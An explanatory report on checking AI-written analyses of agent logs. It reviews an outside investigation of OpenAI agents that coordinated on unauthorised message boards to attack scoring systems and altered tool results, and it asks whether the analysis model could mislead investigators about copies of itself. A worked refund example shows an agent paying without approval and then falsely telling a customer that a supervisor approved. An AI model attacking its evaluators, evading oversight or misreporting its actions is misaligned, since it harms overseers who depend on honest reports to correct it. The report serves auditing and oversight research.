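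Readers of the published version can check even less. The private report to OpenAI contained over 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the parts they were unsure about. Outsiders can judge whether the account is consistent but can't compare it with the transcripts.

The main findings therefore differ in how much support they have:

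| Finding | Method | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts cover nearly all agents on the board | Tracing 100 random messages | OpenAI repeated an earlier version with more messages |
| The board held about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages | Text patterns, mostly written by analysis agents | The investigators sampled each category but did not inspect every pattern |
| Most agents joined the attack to learn about the scoring | An analysis of 100 transcripts by analysis agents | No careful inspection |
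| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Searches by GPT-5.6 Sol | The investigators read the examples it selected |

The finding about motives is central, but its labels are less decisive than they look. Analysis agents recorded an interest in the scoring for 97 of the 100 agents, and in task solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89. Asked for a main motive, they chose the scoring for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to separate. Their conclusion about motives is still plausible, because agents that could already generate the answers had less reason to steal them.

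### Whether an analysis agent could mislead on purpose

GPT-5.6 Sol was investigating an incident in which other copies of itself had taken part. Wijk and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that it lied or deliberately misled them. They add that reading so many transcripts of agents helping one another might have made it more inclined to do the same. They noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any.

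The writer Robin Sloan, in *Digital pantograph*, points out that a sneaky model could read the transcripts of its "cousins" and report that it had found nothing. This risk is greatest for claims that something is absent, because they come with no record to check. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is close to such a claim. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that their own monitoring had found nothing notable so far, but that work was unfinished.

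All the analysis models named in the report are OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues don't describe repeating the search with another company's model, or adding transcripts with known deception to see whether GPT-5.6 Sol reported them. Either test would have given some evidence about its reliability. Ordinary error could explain every mistake they list, including the two accounts of the pull request, and they saw no specific evidence that either agent played down the deception on purpose. A misleading summary is a problem for an auditor whatever caused it, but deliberate deception would be worse because a model could concentrate its errors where people were least likely to look.

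Sloan also argues that people who read documents themselves come up with new questions, whereas a model that reads for them answers only the questions it receives. The investigation partly supports him, because a general search for deception missed the altered tool results, and a dedicated search began only after follow-up work had found examples. But that follow-up also relied on analysis agents, so delegating the reading can still lead to new questions if someone pursues the odd results.

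### The terms of access

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had reported that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they compromised more of its systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not question the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

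OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the text. They took no payment apart from the free credits, but they acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings, though readers can still expect gentler wording than investigators with a legal right of access would use.

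Arnold and Llerena, in *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*, call for an agency able to investigate AI incidents fully. Such an agency could set its own scope and demand complete data, which would have mattered here. After the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it, and OpenAI at first accepted. It supplied the fuller data only for the third visit, after the tracing test had exposed the gap. If the work had ended with the second draft, the investigators would have missed the altered tool results and much of how the agents organised themselves. To OpenAI's credit, it invited them back twice and raised their token limits. However, a right to all the data would not have made a thousand pages of model-written analysis easier to check.

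### Whether oversight is falling behind

Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, and the reading times support this. They also write that there are probably more errors they have not caught, which is convincing because they found many mistakes despite checking only a small part of the output. They believe that a competent human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. Better prompts reduced the mistakes only somewhat.

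Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", from "slop", slang for careless AI-generated material. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. He suggests that they may also have had trouble getting useful analysis from their own sub-agents. He concludes that incidents are becoming harder to understand, and that better models aren't making the work easier fast enough to keep up.

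He also lists reasons why later cases may be harder to investigate. In this case, the agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, their activity was smaller in scale than he expects in future, and they were not generally much more capable than people. The investigators also had no strong reason to expect their analysis agents to sabotage the work.

His claim about the trend is an informed judgement from one incident, and nobody has measured the two rates he compares. A better model also would not remove some causes of the difficulty. The first transcripts covered less than a third of the relevant activity, the logs had no times for individual actions, and the investigators had six days. DiscoveryAgent's auditors likewise did much better when the evidence was easy to find. Companies could fix part of the problem by keeping complete, timestamped logs and giving investigators all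 of them on the first day.

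## How an auditor checks a footnoted answer against the records

An auditor with a one-paragraph answer about a short log can check every sentence, which the METR and Redwood investigators could not do with a thousand pages. Take a new answer to the question of whether the shop's agent had approval before it paid the refund:

> Yes. Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval [R1]. The agent asked a supervisor [R4], who accepted the request at 14:02 [R9]. The approval tool returned "Approval request: approved" [R5], and the refund call succeeded [R6]. A supervisor had therefore approved the refund before the payment [R7]. The log contains no denial.

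The answer looks well documented, but it makes eight claims and only two of them are both true and properly cited.

### Eight checks on one answer

The auditor first splits the answer into claims that could each be true or false independently. The sentence that cites R7 contains two claims, that a supervisor approved the refund and that the approval came before the payment. The sentence about asking a supervisor also contains two, each with its own footnote.

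A program can do the next two checks. It looks up each cited record and finds that the log has no R9, so nothing supports the supervisor's reply at 14:02. It then compares the quotation with R5, character by character. R5 reads "Approval request: queued", so the quotation is false.

An auditor now has to read the remaining records and judge whether they support the claims. R1 contains the $200 rule, and R6 shows that the refund call succeeded. R4 shows only a plan to ask a supervisor. R7 reads "Your refund was supervisor-approved and has been paid". It doesn't show whether the approval came before the payment, so it can't support the claim about timing.

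The auditor reads the records around each citation. R5, which comes right after R4, shows that the request reached the queue, so the agent did ask and the claim only needs a better footnote. But R6 comes right after R5, so the payment went through while the request was still waiting, which casts doubt on another claim.

The auditor then asks who or what produced each record. R7 is a self-report, so it can't support the claim that a supervisor approved the refund either.

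The auditor then searches for records that would make the answer false, using the terms "denied", "declined", "rejected" and "withdrawn". The search for "denied" finds R8.

The search result already disproves the last sentence of the answer. If the search had found nothing, the auditor would still have needed an exhaustive query, such as filtering the log for every result of the approval tool, which returns two records, "queued" and "denied". A claim about numbers, such as "the agent made one request", also needs an exhaustive query, because a ranked search stops after its best k results and so doesn't count all the matches.

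A corrected answer would be: "The approval tool never returned an approval. The refund call succeeded while the approval request was queued [R5, R6], and the request was later denied [R8]. The agent told the customer that a supervisor had approved the refund [R7]." The first sentence has no single record to cite, so its footnote should give the search filter and the number of results.

Each check has a limit, and some errors get past all eight:

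| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | Sentences that are only half supported | Any claim left out of the split |
| Look up each cited record | Fabricated records | Real records that don't support the claim |
| Compare quotations | Altered or invented quotations | False paraphrases, and quotations that stop too early |
| Judge support | Misattribution | Self-reports, if the reader believes them |
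| Read the neighbouring records | Claims that ignore the context | Evidence further away in the log |
| Ask who produced the record | Self-reports presented as events | Tool results that are wrong |
| Search for contrary records | Omissions that the search words match | Omissions in other words |
| Run an exhaustive query | False claims of absence or number | Events that the log doesn't record |

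### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Lawyers have more experience checking AI citations than people in most other professions. In late 2023 and early 2024, the two largest US legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, introduced tools that answer legal questions with links to cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", where a hallucination is false or invented output.

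Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such promises on 202 questions: 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on a particular court or date, 30 that asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false assumption. The Stanford-led team registered the questions publicly before the test, so it could not choose them based on how the tools performed, and scored every answer by hand. Another scorer, who had not seen the first scores, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

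Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in answer to just over one question in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so for one in three. These rates are per answer, and Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, so Westlaw's rate per claim may be closer to the others'.

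The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning it cited a source that doesn't support the claim. For example, a correct statement about the right to same-sex marriage is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The link in such an answer works, so LexisNexis could defend its slogan in a narrow sense.

Some of the errors closely resemble those in answers about agent logs. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it cited a real case by a different judge. Westlaw's tool answered that a court had recognised users' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. A lawyer who relied on that answer would mistake one party's statement for the court's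 finding, and an auditor who accepted R7 would make a similar mistake.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations in a second step and hides cases that are no longer valid. If so, the claims without a link are the most likely to be false. An auditor who checks only the footnotes would miss them, which is another reason to split the whole answer into claims first.

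These results are for products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. None of the later published tests reviewed here repeats it on the same tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US research questions. The four products scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders did not take part. The evidence that the old problem persisted in their tools is only anecdotal. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes Westlaw and LexisNexis answers that sound reasonable but often cite cases that don't support them.

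General chatbots cite cases more accurately than they did in 2023, though they have not improved steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures are minimums because they leave out citations to real cases that don't support the claim.

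### Exact quotations that prove too little

Asking a model for exact quotations makes its answers easier to check, because a program can compare them with the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 invented clinical questions and the relevant sections of four medical guidelines, and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked the wording, allowing for small formatting differences and words omitted with an ellipsis. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone supported every detail of the claim.

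The last column below shows the result after the team searched the same sections for better quotations:

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

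Claude Opus 5 copied its sources almost perfectly, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Nearly all the rest had partial support. The last column suggests that most of these claims were sound and that the model had quoted too little. In the refund log, for example, the exact quotation "Approval request: denied" would support only part of the claim that the supervisor denied the request after the payment. An auditor would also need R6 to check the timing.

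The test was strict because the judge saw only the quotations, whereas a reader can open the whole section. The results still show that passing a quotation check is poor evidence of support. The gap might be smaller for agent logs, since a record such as R5 is short enough to quote in full, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Automatic citation checkers

Reading every cited record takes time, so many teams have another model check whether the records support the answer. The usual method is the one in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), where GPT-4o receives one sentence and the passage it cites, and outputs "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support". This kind of checker doesn't receive the neighbouring records or the ones the answer left out.

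*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as checkers on 624 pairs of claims and web sources. The pairs came from one long report in which the researchers had altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, but the calculus textbook it cited defines the series as infinite. A panel of six models produced the correct labels, and a person reviewed every label.

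The checkers rarely accepted an altered claim. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as crediting something to the wrong person, and nearly all the claims that reversed the truth. Their main fault was rejecting claims that the source did support, which they did between 18% and 47% of the time, depending on the model.

To allow for agreement by luck, Leung and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

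$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If a checker and a person agree on 90% of citations, but would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. For factual support, the eight checkers had kappas between 0.58 and 0.70. The most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but there were no statistically significant differences in their accuracy on factual support. An auditor may therefore do better to spend the money on human labels for a sample.

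People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and the model checkers agreed with one of those annotators on 80.4% to 90.2% of a larger set. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Similarly, the auditor should decide before checking starts whether "the agent ignored the policy" overstates what is in the refund log.

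Because checkers differ in strictness, the reported error rate depends partly on the choice of checker. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) proposes using human-labelled examples to set the score below which a citation is flagged. The auditor chooses what share of the unsupported citations must be flagged, say 95%, and accepts however many false alarms result. The labelled examples have to resemble the citations being audited, so the auditor would need some from the same log.

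Checkers that can search for themselves make other mistakes. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old legal briefs and let agents look up the cases. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented cases and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

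Many of the false alarms came from treating a failed search as proof that a citation was wrong. The test included 132 correct citations to cases that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had similar trouble with academic references. Its automatic verification step matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish a missing source from one it had no access to. An auditor with the whole log avoids this problem because a program can look up R9 in the full list of records. If the auditor has only an export of selected transcripts, a record that the search doesn't find might be in a part of the log that nobody supplied.

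A citation may also lack a flag because the checker never reached it. The GPT-5 agent ran out of steps on 29.5% of the legal excerpts, which explained more than a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues examined. The checker should therefore report "supported" and "not checked" as separate results.

### Letting the checker rewrite the answer

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, tried having software correct answers to legal questions until a checker approved them. One model writes the answer, and the same model then runs separately as a critic. The critic receives the question, the sources and the draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft. It splits the draft into claims and gives each a verdict.

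Measured against the judgments of two people trained in law, the critic found 88% of the poorly supported claims, and 80% of its flags were correct. It was much less reliable at naming the type of error. When the system had to keep rewriting until at least 95% of the claims passed, the share of answers that were correct with valid citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The system rewrote almost every answer, and rewriting tended to make the answers worse.

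One example also shows why claims that something is absent need their own check. Asked whether a contract addresses ownership of intellectual property, the system answered that it does not and cited clause 9, which is about sharing revenue. The critic marked this "unsupported" because clause 9 covers a different topic. That verdict on the citation is right, but no single clause could have supported the claim. Somebody would have to read the whole contract, just as the auditor had to list every result of the approval tool. The system released the answer anyway because its release rule depended on the format, not on the critic's verdicts. A reader who skipped the verdicts would not have known that the central claim had been marked unsupported.

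### Whether readers open the footnotes

Citations can protect a reader only if somebody opens them. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

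In one experiment, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Random links also increased trust, but less than relevant ones did. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Those who checked gave lower ratings, but the experiment doesn't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already doubted the answer.

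People seem to check few references even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, told 12 students to study answers from nine AI systems and evaluate their accuracy. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references.

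Neither experiment involved auditors, who have more reason to check sources than a student asking about autumn leaves. Lawyers do too, yet some file citations they haven't read. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The list includes people without lawyers and doesn't measure how common the problem is among all filings. Still, a company that relies on its auditors to open links should ask them to record which ones they opened and what they found.

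### How many citations to check

If an answer has hundreds of citations, the auditor can check a random sample. Suppose a share p of all the citations is faulty. The chance that n randomly chosen citations all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

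With n = 60, the short formula gives 3/60 = 5%, and the exact value is 4.9%. An auditor who finds no faults in 60 citations can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that at most about 5% of all the citations are faulty. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 citations with no faults.

One failure in 60 gives a best estimate of 1.7%. The upper bound is now the value of p at which a sample of 60 would have no failures or one failure only 5% of the time:

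$$(1-p)^{60}+60\,p\,(1-p)^{59}=0.05$$

The solution is p ≈ 7.7%. Correcting the faulty citation doesn't lower the bound back to 4.9%, because the sample is evidence about the citations nobody checked.

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws citations at random from the whole set and judges each one correctly. If the auditor catches only 80% of faulty citations, 60 passes give a bound of about 6.1% instead of 4.9%. The bound is also too low if the sample comes from a few answers that share a source of error, such as one bad summary. Drawing citations from many answers reduces this problem.

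The result also weights every fault equally, so a footnote that is one record off counts as much as one that presents R7 as an approval. It therefore makes sense to check every citation behind the main conclusion and sample the rest.

### Testing for omissions

A sample of citations can't reveal omissions. Suppose 60 answers about 60 refunds each accurately cite the request and the payment but leave out a later denial. Every citation passes and the bound is 4.9%, yet all 60 answers are misleading. The sample can't include the denials because no answer cites them.

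The auditor therefore has to sample from the records and work back to the answers, as the METR and Redwood investigators did when they traced random messages to transcripts. For the shop, the auditor draws random results from the approval tool and checks whether the answer about each refund reflects them. If 60 results all pass, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of results that the answers fail to reflect.

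A random sample can miss important records when they are rare. If 1% of approval results are denials, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none. The auditor should first list all the denials with an exhaustive query, then sample from that list.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes software that shows a reviewer the unsupported claims in a summary and what the summary left out. A similar tool for agent logs would have to build its list of important facts from the records, because a list built from the answer would have the same gaps as the answer.

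The auditor can also plant questions with known answers. The auditor first finds refunds where a denial followed the payment, either by reading some records by hand or by running a short program. The auditor then mixes questions about these refunds with the ordinary ones sent to the answering model, and counts how many answers report the denial. If an answer omits it, the auditor checks the list of records that the search returned. If the denial is missing from the list, the search failed, and if it is there, the model failed to report it.

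A few of the planted questions, such as why the supervisor refused, should have no answer in the log, so that the auditor can see whether the model invents one. The auditor can also plant whole records in a copy of the log, but obvious ones will make the model look better than it is. In the RecordRoute experiments on failed runs, the method found planted errors far more often than natural ones. Real cases that a person has already worked out are probably a better test.

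### An investigation tool that lists what it could not verify

Software can also make an answer easier to check before the auditor sees it. *Building an AI Investigations Feature* (Puiu, 2026) describes a tool that explains problems with customers' orders, such as a charge after a cancellation. The log records the actions of a company's ordinary software rather than those of an AI agent, but the questions are much like those about the refund.

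The tool gathers evidence with one database query instead of ranked search. Each event in the company's log carries an order number, so the query returns every event for an order, oldest first. An analysis agent receives this list, the order and related documents. It can also read the company's code, but it can't change anything. One run had 100 events and about 86,000 characters of context, which is short enough for a model to read whole.

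This was not enough to prevent errors. The first version claimed that a document had "failed to expire" and built a theory on that, when the system had deleted the document correctly. Puiu then added rules to the prompt that require the agent to cite specific events or lines of code, label anything unverified as an assumption, and treat missing records as unknown. Every report must also end with an "Information Needed" section, which lists the assumptions the agent couldn't verify and the data that would settle them.

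For the refund, the model might use that section to request the bank's record of the $240 payment and any approval given outside the tool. Both requests are useful, and an ordinary cited answer has no obvious place for them. The rule about missing records is a sensible default, but it can be too cautious. If the auditor knows that the log keeps every result from the approval tool and finds no approval among them, that is good evidence that the tool never returned one.

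Puiu reports that the new rules made the output good enough to put in a support ticket but gives no error rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The "Information Needed" section depends on the agent flagging its own uncertainty, and an agent that treated R7 as true would have no reason to list the approval there. Some evidence never reaches the agent, because the software filters out deleted orders and blanks certain payment fields. Staff can ask follow-up questions, but these go to the same agent run, which still has its first analysis in context. A wrong explanation could carry over into the later answers, so a second opinion should start from the records in a new run.
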